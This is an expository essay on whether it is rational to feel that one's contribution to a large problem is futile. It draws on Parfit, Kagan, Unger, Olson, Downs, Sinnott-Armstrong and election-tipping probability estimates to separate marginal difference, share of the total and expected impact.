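# Individual causal share and whether it is rational to feel that one's contribution is futile

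## The futility argument and the ideas it rests on

The futility argument is that when a problem is large and my own act will change the outcome little or not at all, I have little or no reason to do it. Philosophers discuss it in connection with voting, charity, meat-eating and climate change, but most people who reach it do so on their own. For example, someone reads that millions of people are starving, or that artificial intelligence (AI) might end in catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They consider sending fifty dollars, writing to a legislator or changing career, and then think that nothing they do will matter.

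The thought that one's contribution is futile often comes with a sinking feeling, but it is also a claim about reasons, and it may be correct. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, calls its philosophical form the inefficacy argument: if one act makes no difference to the outcome, you have no "outcome-related reason" to choose otherwise. Much of the debate is about duty, for instance whether it is wrong to drive to work when the climate will be the same either way. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, points out that the problem is not limited to duty. If taking the subway makes no difference, it is hard to see why anyone should bother, whether or not they are obliged to. Political action faces the same problem, since a government is very unlikely to decide differently because of one more signature on a petition.

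### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the reasoning looks like this:

1. The problem is vast, and what other people do will settle nearly all of how it turns out.
2. Whatever I do, the outcome will be the same, or so nearly the same that the change is negligible.
3. An act that leaves the outcome the same, or negligibly changed, helps little or not at all.
4. How much reason I have to act depends only on how much my act helps.
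5. So I have little or no reason to act.

Few people dispute premise 1. The argument relies mostly on premise 2, which does not follow from premise 1, because one person's act can have some chance of changing an outcome that depends almost entirely on other people. The expected-impact reply challenges premise 2 on this ground. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argues that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit matters, because the size of the benefit roughly offsets the smallness of the chance. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against the versions of this reply made by Parfit, Peter Singer and others.

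Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, thinks Premise 3 is mistaken, though it looks like a truism. The standard test case is Parfit's. Ten thousand men lie in the desert in painful thirst. Ten thousand other people each have a pint of water they can pour into a cart, which will divide the water equally among the men. One pint gives each man an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop. This is an imperceptible effect, meaning one too small for the recipient to notice. Nefsky suggests that pouring in the pint can still be real progress towards relieving the thirst, even if no single pint ever makes the difference between one outcome and another.

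Other philosophers accept that the act does not help but reject premise 4. They think a reason to act can come from belonging to a group that helps, from fairness, or from what the act expresses. Parfit argues similarly that even when your act alone benefits nobody, you may be obliged to do it if it belongs to a set of acts that together benefit people.

A more modest argument keeps premise 4 and gives up premise 2. Its defenders accept that my act may do a lot of good. They deny only that it does more good because it is aimed at a huge problem rather than a small one.

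The full futility argument is sometimes right. Suppose everyone else is determined to bring about some harm and is certain to succeed whatever I do. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) treats standing aside as sensible in this case and places the fault with the others. A reply to the futility argument is too strong if it forbids standing aside here.

### Five quantities that are easy to confuse

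"Nothing I do will matter" can mean several things, and an invented case helps to distinguish them. An epidemic will kill 1,000 people in a remote valley. If at least 60 people each give $100, a charity can charter one plane carrying enough medicine to save 300 of the valley's people. With fewer gifts the plane will not fly, and gifts beyond the sixtieth add nothing. You are deciding whether to give, and as far as you can tell, the number of others who will give is equally likely to be anything from 40 to 89. In the end 74 others give, and you do too, making 75 gifts in total.

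| Quantity | Definition | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Problem size | the total harm at stake, whoever acts | 1,000 deaths |
| Threshold | a number of contributions at which the outcome changes all at once | 60 gifts |
| Share of the total | the whole result divided among those who produced it | 300 ÷ 75 = 4 lives |
| Marginal difference | how much better the outcome is if you act than if you do not, with everyone else responding as they would | 0 lives |
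| Expected impact | each possible difference your act could make, multiplied by its probability, and summed | 1/50 × 300 = 6 lives |

The marginal difference is zero because the other 74 gifts were already enough, but you could not have known that beforehand. Your gift makes a difference only if exactly 59 others give, which is one of fifty equally likely numbers, and in that case it saves all 300 lives. So when you gave the $100, it was expected to save six lives, even though it turned out to change nothing. Someone who looks back and concludes that giving was pointless is judging the decision by its actual effect instead of its expected effect.

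If exactly 59 others had given, your gift would have made a marginal difference of 300 lives, and so would everyone else's, because the plane needed all sixty gifts. Those sixty marginal differences add up to 18,000 lives, but only 1,000 people in the valley were in danger. Marginal differences are therefore not parts of a result and need not sum to it. Shares do sum to it, which is much of their appeal, though Parfit argues that they are a bad guide to what to do.

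Your marginal difference also depends on how everyone else would respond if you didn't give. If a wealthy donor would supply any missing gift, that difference is zero even when exactly 59 others give.

If the epidemic spreads so that 100,000 people will die, and the plane still saves 300, problem size grows a hundredfold while the other figures stay the same. A person who was willing to give for the valley may now feel much less willing, because 99,700 people will die even if the plane flies, although the $100 buys exactly what it did before.

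### The feeling and the judgment

Unger (1996), in *Living High and Letting Die*, calls the reasoning that this example invites "futility thinking". You begin with the correct judgment that there is strong reason to help people in great need. But you also know that, whatever you do, very many of them will go on suffering, and you come to think of the needy mainly as members of that overwhelming group. Effective help then seems futile, like taking one drop from a sea of trouble, and you end by judging, wrongly in Unger's view, that there is no strong reason to help any of them. Unger does not insist that the thoughts occur in this order, but holds that you would have kept the first judgment if you had not known about all the people you could not help.

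As evidence, Unger reports how people react to a series of stories about theft. You discover a remote village in the Amazon where ten people are dying of a curable disease, and the only way to save them is to take a million dollars from a billionaire's account. Unger says that most people approve, and that most still approve when there are three such villages and you can save only one. When there are three hundred, and nearly 3,000 people will die whatever you do, most disapprove, especially if this is the first version they hear. The theft saves ten lives in every version. Unger concedes that other bad habits of mind also distort these reactions, so the stories do not isolate the effect of futility thinking. But they show how people's judgments about reasons could change even when the act would do the same amount of good.

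In Unger's account the feeling changes the judgment, but each can also occur without the other. *Hope and Despair at the Kantian Chicken Factory* discusses people who like meat and still believe that eating it is wrong, but eat it anyway because the apparent uselessness of their private choices has sapped their will to act on that belief. Conversely, a potential donor who learns that the plane already has its sixty gifts can conclude that another would be wasted without feeling any despair.

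Whether it is rational to feel that one's contribution is futile depends partly on whether it is true that the contribution is futile. In *Climate change*, McKinnon (2014) argues that people who despair over their own carbon emissions rely on unsound judgments that cutting emissions is ineffective and that they cannot make a difference by doing so. *In Defence of Despair about Climate Breakdown* replies that despair can be a fitting response, because the power to act on the climate really is scattered among a great many agents and despair represents that situation accurately. Both assess despair by whether it fits the facts, but they disagree about what the facts are. If despair also makes people apathetic, that is a reason to want to be rid of it, but it has no bearing on whether the feeling is accurate.

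### The oil-pond birds

People often respond about equally to problems of very different size, a pattern known as scope insensitivity. The most famous example comes from Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. Contingent valuation surveys put a price on things nobody sells, such as wildlife, by asking people what they would pay to protect them. Exxon funded the work after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, expecting public authorities to base a damages claim on such surveys. Exxon stood to gain if the method failed, though the researchers report that the company had no influence on what they studied or how.

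In May and June 1991, recruiters at two shopping malls, one in suburban Atlanta and one in a more rural area to the north, gave 1,205 adults a questionnaire about migrating waterfowl that die in ponds of waste oil. It described a rule that would make owners cover the ponds with wire netting, at a cost that oil companies would pass on to consumers. Respondents were randomly assigned to read that the netting would save about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, described respectively as much less than 1 percent, less than 1 percent, or about 2 percent of the region's 8.5 million migrating waterfowl. They then wrote down the most that their household "would agree to pay each year in higher prices" for the netting.

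The team set aside about 29 percent of the answers, mostly because they contained no figure or a zero given in protest. Among the remaining answers, the average payments in the three groups were $80, $78 and $88. The median was $25 in each group, and the groups did not differ significantly on any statistical test.

The blog post *Scope Insensitivity* treats these flat payments as a plain error. It suggests that people may picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and pay according to how the picture makes them feel, or that they may be buying the sense of having done their duty. Desvousges and colleagues tested neither explanation, and state that their study does not show what caused the result. Other studies that the post cites found some response to size, but far too little. For example, when the risk from chlorinated drinking water rose by a factor of 600, the amount people would pay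 to avoid it rose from $3.78 to $15.23.

The futility argument suggests a kinder reading. If a household has $80 to give and netting costs $4 for each bird it saves, the money saves 20 birds whether 2,000 are dying or 200,000. If reasons to give depend on the marginal difference a gift makes, the same payment is the right response to all three versions, and anyone who pays a hundred times more for the larger problem needs to justify doing so.

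This defence needs the milder form of premise 2, on which the act does a little good. If one household's payment did no good at all, there would be no reason to pay, and the sensible answer would be zero at every size. But only about 12 percent of respondents gave a zero that the researchers accepted as sincere.

In a comment on *Scope Insensitivity*, a reader defends the flat payments differently. The reader argues that someone who would spend $100 on ten swans can't be expected to find a million dollars for 100,000, so a sensible person faced with a huge problem might pay a fair share, the sum that would be enough if a reasonable number of others paid it too. Limited budgets explain why payments don't rise a hundredfold, but not why a median payment of $25 a year doesn't rise at all.

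Both defences treat the payment as a donation, but the questionnaire asked what the whole result was worth to the household, on the understanding that everyone would pay through higher prices. The answer ought to grow with the number of birds saved, however small one household's part in saving them. Respondents may have answered a different question, though. In early focus groups, many people estimated what the programme would cost instead of what it was worth to them, so the researchers added a sentence in bold type to stop this. Anyone who still estimated the cost had good reason to name the same sum in every version, because the versions differed in the number of dead birds but not in the ponds.

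That detail is a problem for the donation reading too. If the same ponds kill a hundred times as many birds, the same netting, and so a household's $80, saves a hundred times as many. The price stays at $4 a bird only if a larger toll means proportionally more ponds to cover. So it is reasonable for a donor to give the same amount to a larger problem when that money would do no more good there, but the questionnaire gave its readers little reason to think this was such a case.

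## The case that a problem's size gives you no stronger reason to help

A medical example shows more clearly than the oil ponds that a gift can do as much good against a large problem as against a small one. One course of medicine cures a certain disease, and a clinic will treat 100 more patients if you give it $1,000. Whether 1,000 or 1,000,000 people in the clinic's district have the disease, your gift cures 100 of them, and those people are just as ill and gain just as much by recovering. If the good your gift does is what gives you reason to make it, you have the same reason in both cases, and anyone who is moved equally by the two appeals is responding correctly.

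The example relies on the principle that reasons to help come from the marginal difference an act makes. Parfit defends that principle with two rescue stories. In the first, a hundred people will die unless at least four rescuers go to them. Four are already going, and you can either join them or save ten other people on your own. If you join, you will be one of five people who save a hundred, so your share will be twenty lives. But the hundred will survive without you and the ten will not, so you should save the ten. In the second story, only three other rescuers are available, so all hundred people will die if you stay away, though you could save fifty people elsewhere. Now you should join. A hundred lives are at stake in both stories, but they give you a reason to join only when they depend on what you do.

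The same point follows from a formula used by effective altruists, who try to work out where their help does the most good. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* defines the good a dollar does as the value of solving one percent of a problem, multiplied by the percentage that the dollar solves. In the small district, one percent of the problem is 10 patients, and $1,000 solves ten percent of it. In the large district, one percent is 10,000 patients, and $1,000 solves a hundredth of one percent. Both products come to 100 patients. Giving to the large district can seem far more urgent to someone who looks only at the 10,000, or futile to someone who looks only at the hundredth of a percent, because each of them ignores the other factor.

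The good you do sometimes depends on the size of the problem. Charity Entrepreneurship, in *Why we look at the limiting factor instead of the problem scale*, reports that scale is "quite a poor indicator" of how promising an area is, because some other limit usually stops a charity's growth first. *How scale is often misused as a metric* gives the example of a charity that performs surgery, which will probably run short of skilled staff before it runs short of patients. Charity Entrepreneurship makes an exception for a nearly eradicated disease, where the number of remaining cases may be the limit. Likewise, if only 60 people in the clinic's district were ill, your $1,000 could cure no more than 60. The good your money does grows with the number of people who are ill until that number reaches 100.

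A problem's size does matter when you give to research. Everyone with the disease can use a cheaper cure, so you have far more reason to fund the search for one if a million people have the disease than if a thousand do. Size may also matter when an act has a small chance of deciding the whole outcome, and the expected-impact reply starts from that possibility. These exceptions narrow the view to the claim that a problem's size matters only when it changes how much difference you can make.

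### No stronger, weaker, or none

The two districts show that your reason to give is no stronger where the problem is larger. It would be weaker only if your gift did less good in the large district, and you would have no reason to give there only if your gift did no good. People easily miss these differences and go from thinking the reason is no stronger to thinking it is weaker, and then to thinking there is none.

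People tend to value the same help less when the problem is larger. *Quantitative biases (the ‘distorted altruist’)*, an online chapter on errors in charitable giving, reports that Baron (1997) traces this to a confusion between quantities and classes it as "contamination by an irrelevant factor". The size of the problem is irrelevant in the clinic example because the 999,900 people your gift leaves untreated would be just as ill if you kept your money, and their illness doesn't reduce the benefit to the 100 who recover.

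Suppose, though, that the disease is contagious and that recovery gives no immunity. In the small district, other charities can treat the remaining 900 people in the same week, so your 100 patients stay well for years. In the large district, hundreds of thousands of people remain ill, and your 100 patients catch the disease again within two months. The same $1,000 now buys much less health in the large district, so you have less reason to give there. The untreated people matter here because they reinfect your patients. If the clinic performed cataract operations instead, each patient would keep their sight however many others were still waiting. So a donor who feels discouraged by the people they cannot reach can check whether those people's situation will undo the help that others receive.

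There may also be a stronger reason to work on a small problem because it can be solved completely. Curing the last 100 cases of a disease in the world protects everyone who would have caught it later, while curing 100 of a million cases does not. Again, the reason is stronger because the act does more good.

Neither contagion nor the chance of eradication shows that there is no reason to help. Two months of health for 100 people is still a benefit. A hundredth of one percent of a million people is 100 people, and someone who says that the gift achieves nothing has usually rounded that percentage down to zero.

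Suppose instead that the clinic has to divide its medicine equally among everyone in the district who is ill. In the large district, your 100 courses would give each patient one ten-thousandth of a course, which may cure nobody. The size of the problem now matters a great deal, because it dilutes what you give. The best-known arguments for "no reason" are about problems of this kind, in which each person's contribution is pooled with everyone else's before it reaches anybody.

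### Prices, elections and the climate

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argues that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not work for its common goal unless someone forces them to or offers them a separate reward. This contradicts the common belief that groups with a shared interest will act on it. For example, all farmers gain if crop prices rise, and prices rise if farmers grow less. But a farmer who grows less bears the whole cost of doing so, barely changes the price, and benefits from any rise that other farmers bring about. Olson's main evidence comes from trade unions, and he credits the survival of the large national ones mostly to compulsory membership. According to Ostrom, in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, other scholars soon named Olson's conclusion the "zero contribution thesis".

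Olson claims that the conclusion doesn't depend on self-interest and also holds for people who want to help others. A farmer who cared only about other farmers would still not cut production, because nobody would notice the benefit. Olson compares such a sacrifice to trying to hold back a flood with a pail, and thinks that even the people in the flood's path would consider the person with the pail a crank.

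Olson admits that the pail lowers the river by an infinitesimal amount. The argument must therefore also assume that an effect nobody can notice gives nobody a reason to act, which is disputed. Olson's unselfish farmer still helps people, but gives the money or effort to someone who will feel the benefit. A donor who followed this advice would willingly pay for 100 whole cures in a district of a million sick people. Olson also says that the theory can be extended to philanthropic groups but is not particularly useful for studying them.

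Elections differ from prices because a single vote usually changes nothing. In *Economic Theory of Political Action* (1957), Downs asks how much effort a rational citizen should put into finding out which party would serve them best. Voting for the right party benefits the citizen only if that vote decides the election. Because voting takes little effort, many people vote, and the chance of casting the deciding vote is almost always negligible. Even a little effort spent becoming informed then outweighs the expected benefit, however much the citizen would lose if the wrong party won. Downs concludes that political ignorance is rational for most people. The exceptions are those who enjoy politics, expect a very close result, or want to influence other voters or the government.

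Downs's argument is about becoming informed, and it includes only what the citizen personally stands to gain or lose. A voter who also considers the effects on everyone else in the country has far more at stake, with the same tiny chance of changing the result, so Downs's calculation does not show what an altruist should do.

In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) argues that individuals have no moral obligation to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions. His example is driving a gas-guzzling car for fun on a Sunday afternoon. Climate change will happen whether or not you take the drive, and the drive could not cause it alone. He compares the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river that is already flooding.

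Sinnott-Armstrong accepts that an act can sometimes cause harm even though the harm would have happened without it. Suppose five people are pushing a car over a cliff with someone inside, and three would be enough. If you join in, you cause harm too. Sinnott-Armstrong says this is because you intend the harm and are doing something unusual, whereas the Sunday driver does neither. A teaching outline of *It's Not My Fault* objects that someone who joined in only for the exercise, knowing about the passenger, would also be responsible. That seems right. The requirement that the act be unusual is no better, because climate change comes largely from ordinary acts, and on this account hardly anyone who performs them would be causing it.

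Sinnott-Armstrong also argues that being part of a harmful group is not enough to make the drive wrong. If everyone at an airport is talking so loudly that some passengers miss their flights, you do nothing wrong by talking loudly too, as long as the noise would be just as harmful without you. This comparison is more persuasive than the one with the car, but it assumes that one more voice, or one more drive, makes no difference.

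Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that you have no obligation. Sinnott-Armstrong allows that it is morally better not to drive wastefully, and he thinks individuals do have an obligation to press their governments to act on the climate. On his view, you need not fill a crack in an unsafe bridge yourself, but you should urge the government to repair it. The teaching outline raises the worry that if one drive is too small to matter, one letter to a politician would seem too small as well. Anyone who excuses the drive but requires the letter has to show that the letter is more likely to make a difference.

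*What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* (Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong 2018) defends a similar conclusion, limited to "reasonable amounts" of emissions. Budolfson argues against some of Sinnott-Armstrong's views on climate ethics but defends a related principle that you are not required to do something you know is both burdensome and futile. This principle doesn't cover the many people who feel that their act is futile but are only guessing.

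### Drops of water and harmless torturers

Real prices, elections and climates are complicated enough that someone can always suspect a hidden effect. Parfit's imaginary cases remove most of the complications.

In one version of the Drops of Water, a case in *Reasons and Persons*, a thousand altruists each have a pint of water to pour into a cart for a thousand thirsty men in the desert. If a hundred altruists have already poured, every man will get at least a tenth of a pint. Parfit assumes that none of the men could then notice an extra thousandth of a pint. If they could, the story would only need more men and more altruists. So no man will notice whether any one of the other nine hundred altruists pours. Yet if all nine hundred keep their water, each man drinks only a tenth of a pint and stays painfully thirsty, whereas if they all pour, each man drinks a full pint.

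Parfit denies that each altruist in effect gives one man one pint, because the cart divides the water equally and no man would have lost a whole pint if you had kept yours. In the clinic case, by contrast, 100 people stay ill if you don't give the $1,000. Parfit does agree that pouring is pointless when the cart is already full, since your pint would only make a pint overflow down a drain. But if the cart still has room, the men will drink the water you add.

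Parfit's Harmless Torturers case is a version of his Drops of Water case that involves harm instead of help. In the Bad Old Days, as he calls them, a thousand torturers each have one victim, who is already in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference any single turn makes, but by the end is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

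Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* describes a dial with a thousand settings that controls the electric current through a single victim. The lowest setting gives no current and the highest causes excruciating pain, but the victim cannot tell any two neighbouring settings apart. A thousand people each turn the dial up one notch. Each can claim that the victim would have suffered just as badly without their turn.

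Almost nobody thinks that the new method makes the torturers innocent. Parfit points out that if an act can't be wrong when its effects are too small to notice, then the torturers in the Bad Old Days never acted wrongly either, because even then the effect of each turn of the switch was imperceptible.

In another case, only one torturer comes to work. By coincidence, the victims are already in about as much pain as five hundred turns of the switch would cause, and he presses the button once. Parfit is inclined to think this is wrong, but reports that many people disagree, because this torturer is not part of a group that together causes severe pain. If they are right, the Harmless Torturers' acts are wrong because of what the torturers do together.

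Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes a less exotic case. One factory dumps poison in a stream and kills a girl in the village below. Another sends its waste up a tall smokestack, and the wind scatters it so widely that nobody ever breathes in more than one molecule from that plant. Thousands of factories do the same, and many people fall ill. Each owner can say that a single molecule never made anyone sick, but Kagan goes on to argue that in cases like this it is not really true that each act makes no difference.

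### When everyone reasons the same way

If each altruist in the desert concludes that there is no reason to pour, and acts on this, nobody pours. Fanciullo observes in *What Is the Point of Helping?* that the men then stay thirsty, although none of the altruists has made an obvious error in reasoning or shown a flaw of character. Downs makes the same point about politics. Everyone would gain from a well-informed electorate, but when every citizen leaves the effort to others, nobody gets the benefit. The resulting election "does not reflect the true consent of the governed" (Downs's book, quoted in DBx 2017).

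In a story by Parfit, each fisherman on a large lake can catch more by not holding back, and this affects any other fisherman only trivially. Because they all think that trivial effects don't matter morally, none of them holds back. Within a few seasons they cannot feed their children, though none of them did anything they believed to be wrong.

Some philosophers accept results like these. Fanciullo cites Tännsjö (1989) for the view that such cases are merely unfortunate, like failures of coordination, and that no individual has done anything wrong. This position is consistent, but uncomfortable for anyone who started out caring about the thirsty men. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, have particular trouble with it because, as Kagan says, the outcome is bad by their own standard, and bad precisely because of what everyone did.

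*When is inefficacy objectionable*, which accepts standing aside when everyone else is set on doing harm, narrows the charge of self-defeat. A moral theory defeats itself only if the people who follow it correctly jointly bring about something they all abhor. Suppose meat producers will not cut back until 10,000 more people stop buying meat, and only 3,000 would stop even if morality required it. Those 3,000 can achieve nothing together, so a theory that excuses each of them does not defeat itself. If 50,000 would stop, they can succeed together, but then none of them has good grounds for confidence that their own choice will have no effect.

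This defence works well for meat, where the outcome changes at some threshold. It does not help someone who insists that each pint in the desert does nothing for anyone, because the men will still go thirsty even if everyone with a pint is willing to follow the theory.

The more modest view, that a larger problem gives you no stronger reason to help, does not have this trouble. Suppose 10,010 people each have $1,000 and each asks what difference their own gift would make. Ten gifts cure everyone in the small district. An eleventh would cure nobody there, so anyone who knows about the first ten will give to the large district, where 10,000 gifts cure all one million patients. The large district needs a thousand times as many donors, but each of them has the same reason to give as each of the ten. If people instead gave less readily to larger problems, the district with the most patients would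 also have the most untreated people.

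## The expected-impact reply: small chances of tipping a large outcome

A donor to the clinic knows roughly what the gift will do. People who vote or give up meat usually don't know what their act will do, and it will probably change nothing. The expected-impact reply accepts this, but holds that the act may still have a small chance of changing a great deal, and that a small chance of a huge benefit can be worth as much as a modest benefit that is certain. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, traces the reply to Peter Singer, Parfit, Alastair Norcross and Kagan. If they are right, premise 2 of the futility argument rests on confusing a small chance of making a difference with no chance.

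### The butcher's crate

In Kagan's example, chickens come 25 to a crate, and a supermarket butcher orders another crate whenever 25 have sold. If 24 have sold since the last order, buying the next one means that 25 more chickens will live and die on a factory farm. At any other point, buying a chicken changes nothing.

Real counters have no such light. All you know is that you have one chance in 25 of triggering an order, and that the order would be for 25 chickens:

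1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

So your purchase will probably affect no chickens at all, but its expected effect is one chicken.

If the butcher orders 144 chickens at a time instead of 25, your chance of triggering an order falls to one in 144, but the order grows to 144, so your expected effect is still one chicken. You don't need to know the order size, as long as the butcher orders about as many chickens as customers buy. A butcher who didn't would soon run out or be left with chickens that spoil.

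Kagan then corrects a simplification in the story. Whether you make a difference depends on the day's total, not on whether you are the 25th customer. If exactly 25 people buy a chicken that day, all of them make a difference, because if any one of them had stayed at home, the butcher would have sold 24 and ordered nothing. If 67 people buy, none of them does. Even the 50th customer, who turned the light red, makes no difference, because the next customer would have turned it red instead. If you have no idea what the total will be, it is as likely to be an exact multiple of 25 as to leave any particular remainder, so your chance of making a difference is still one in 25.

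Someone who gives up buying one chicken a week avoids 520 purchases in ten years. On these figures, they should expect about 499 of those decisions to change nothing and about 21 to cancel a crate each, or roughly 520 chickens in total.

### Why the steps must add up

The butcher's arithmetic is one case of a general result. Let f(k) be the value of the outcome when k people contribute. If m other people contribute, your marginal difference is f(m+1) − f(m). You don't know m, but assume that it is equally likely to be any number from 0 to n−1. In other words, your contribution is equally likely to be any of the n steps that lead from nobody contributing to n people contributing. Your expected impact is then the average of those steps:

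(1/n) × { [f(1) − f(0)] + [f(2) − f(1)] + … + [f(n) − f(n−1)] }

Every term except f(0) and f(n) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave

[f(n) − f(0)] / n

The average effect per contribution is the total effect of n contributions divided by n, however that total is distributed among them. Four contributions might add 0, 5, 0 and 15 units of benefit, or the first three might add nothing and the fourth all 20. The average is 5 units in both cases.

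The same cancellation works for any run of equally likely numbers. In the epidemic example, between 40 and 89 other people would give, so your expected impact was [f(90) − f(40)] / 50 = 300 / 50 = 6 lives, as in the table.

The formula resembles a share of the total, which Parfit and Kagan both reject as a guide to action. Kagan objects that you cannot tell from your share whether your own act makes a difference. Expected impact does depend on that. If you learn that the plane already has its sixty gifts, your expected impact drops from six lives to zero, but dividing the 300 lives among all the donors still gives you a share. The two figures agree only when you are equally likely to be adding each step, from the first to the last.

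Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that very small increments behave like this. Oil makes an engine less likely to fail, but they find it implausible that one molecule of oil lowers the probability of failure by 1/10²⁵. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies in a blog post, *Emergence and Incremental Probability* (2022), that some molecule must lower it by at least that much. If adding a drop of 10²³ molecules one by one lowers the probability by 1/100 in total, the individual reductions can't all be smaller than 1/10²⁵, because they would then add up to less than 1/100. The first molecule may well lower the probability by much less than the average, but then others lower it by more.

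Chappell's earlier post, *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020), gives an example from physics. Water needs at least 275 molecules to form the crystal structure of ice. No molecule is icy by itself, yet adding the 275th makes the difference between ice and no ice.

The cancellation requires a finite number of steps. Hedden imagines infinitely many people who each have a switch. Everyone goes to heaven if only finitely many people flip their switches, and to hell if infinitely many do. No single flip can turn a finite number into an infinite one, so each person's expected impact is zero even though the total effect is as large as an effect could be. This problem doesn't arise in elections or supermarkets, because the number of people involved is finite.

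### What you have to be ignorant of

The expected-impact reply assumes that your contribution is equally likely to fall at any step, but sometimes you know that it isn't. Kagan imagines that the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption phone you and prove that the butcher orders in multiples of 25 and that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. Your purchase would be the 67th, so its expected effect on chickens is zero. Kagan accepts that someone who judges acts by their results then has no objection to the purchase, leaving aside any influence on other shoppers.

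Hedden points out that learning more about the thresholds and other people's behaviour will usually lower your expected impact, but will raise it sharply in the rare case where you learn that you are right at a threshold. The reply still doesn't depend on ignorance. If 25 shoppers on 25 different days each got an accurate phone call about the effect of their purchase, you would expect 24 of them to hear that it did nothing and one to hear that it added 25 chickens. The calls would identify that shopper, but the average would still be one chicken per shopper.

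The assumption is easier to defend for the butcher than for the plane. You might be confident that the shop will sell between 100 and 200 chickens today and still have no idea whether the total will be a multiple of 25. The plane has only one threshold, so if you knew only that at least a thousand other people would give, you would know that your gift was useless. Critics such as Budolfson argue that shoppers are less ignorant than Kagan assumes, because buffers in the supply chain make a purchase unlikely to affect the farm.

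### The chance of deciding an election

An election is more like the plane example than the butcher's counter. The result changes at only one threshold, and people can tell from polls roughly how far away it is. So a voter can't assume that their vote has the average effect, and has to estimate the chance that it changes the result.

People have long thought that one person's chance of tipping a large outcome is tiny. Xia (2022), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, quotes two early statements of this idea. Condorcet wrote in 1785 that where there are a great many voters, "each voter's influence is very small", and Hegel wrote in 1821 that a single vote among a multitude "is of no significance". Condorcet's claim does not imply Hegel's. In *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), Chappell calls the mistake of treating a tiny chance as no chance "rounding to zero".

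Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, a letter to the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, calculated the value of a vote to someone who cares about everyone in the country. He used a published estimate that one vote had a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a US presidential election. There were then about 200 million Americans, so the expected benefit of a vote for the better candidate was twice the average benefit per person. If voting takes $10 worth of time and trouble, it is worth doing as long as the better candidate would leave the average American more than $5 better off. Parfit thought one would have to be "pretty cynical" to doubt that the better candidate would do so.

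Later estimates use polls and forecasts. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, did the calculation a week before the 2008 election, multiplying the probability that the winner would need the voter's state by the probability that the state's vote would be tied in that case. Gelman (2016) and Pierre-Antoine Kremp, who had built an election forecast, applied the same method to the 2016 race. According to Neyman (2024), in *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election*, the forecaster Nate Silver's model implied that an extra percentage point for Kamala Harris in Pennsylvania, about 68,000 votes, would raise her chance of winning the presidency by about two percentage points. Applying the averaging formula, 2 percent divided by 68,000 is about 1 in 3.4 million per vote.

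| Election | Voter | Chance that one vote decides it |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | average American voter | 1 in 60 million |
| 2008 | New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire, Colorado | 1 in 10 million |
| 2016 | New Hampshire, Colorado | 1 in 1 million |
| 2016 | Nevada, Wisconsin, Pennsylvania | 1 in 2 million |
| 2016 | safest states, such as Oklahoma | around 1 in a billion or less |
| 2024 | Pennsylvania | 1 in 3.4 million |
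| 2024 | average American voter | about 1 in 28 million |

The 2024 figures date from about two months before the election. Neyman repeated the estimate for Pennsylvania a week before polling day, when the race was still close, and got about 1 in 1 million. Donald Trump then won the state by well over 100,000 votes, so no single vote decided the result there. But that has no bearing on whether it made sense to vote, just as the 75 gifts had no bearing on whether it made sense to give.

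The expected benefit of a vote can be large enough to matter. If the better candidate would leave each of 300 million Americans $100 better off, a total of $30 billion, then an average vote in 2008 was worth $500 to the country in expectation, and a vote in New Mexico $3,000. A vote with a one-in-a-billion chance of deciding the election would be worth $30. A voter who counted only their own $100, as in Downs's calculation, would value an average vote at less than a thousandth of a cent.

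These figures hold only if you know which candidate is better. If you are 75 percent sure, and tipping the election to the worse candidate would do as much harm as tipping it to the better one would do good, the $500 falls to $250, and at 50 percent it falls to zero.

Some people object that no single vote could decide a presidential election, because lawyers and courts would settle any result that close. Gelman answers that your vote could be the one that triggers the recount or the lawsuit. A candidate's chance of winning rises from nearly zero to nearly one between a landslide loss and a landslide win. Courts can spread that rise over many votes or move it to a different margin, but the increases from individual votes must still add up to nearly one.

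In the comments on Gelman's post, a reader raised a better objection, that people who are willing to cheat will push any nearly tied count away from a tie, so a tie is much less likely than the forecasts suggest. Gelman thought that allowing for this might reduce a chance of 1 in a million to 0.9 in a million. Cheating probably moves the point at which one vote matters. If one side can always fraudulently add 5,000 votes, the other side needs an honest lead of 5,000 to win, and one honest vote can decide whether it gets there. That margin is about as likely as a tie when forecasts are uncertain by several percentage points.

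Gelman regards the figures near 1 in a million as fairly solid, and those near 1 in a billion as speculative and dependent on the model. So the expected-impact reply gives voters in close states a strong answer to the futility argument, but voters in Oklahoma a much weaker one. Gelman would still encourage Oklahomans to vote, partly because the national margin affects how much authority people think the winner has.

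### When a larger problem gives you more reason

Whether your reason to act grows with the size of the problem depends on how your chance of tipping the outcome changes as the outcome gets larger. The butcher and voting examples do not yet show that it grows.

Suppose everyone votes and the leading candidate's share is equally likely to be anything from 45 to 55 percent. In a country of a million people, the candidate could get any of about 100,000 vote totals, so your vote has about one chance in 100,000 of being decisive. In a country of 100 million, the chance is about one in 10 million, but the hundredfold increase in people who could benefit offsets the smaller chance. If the better candidate is worth $100 to each person, the expected benefit of your vote is about $1,000 in both countries.

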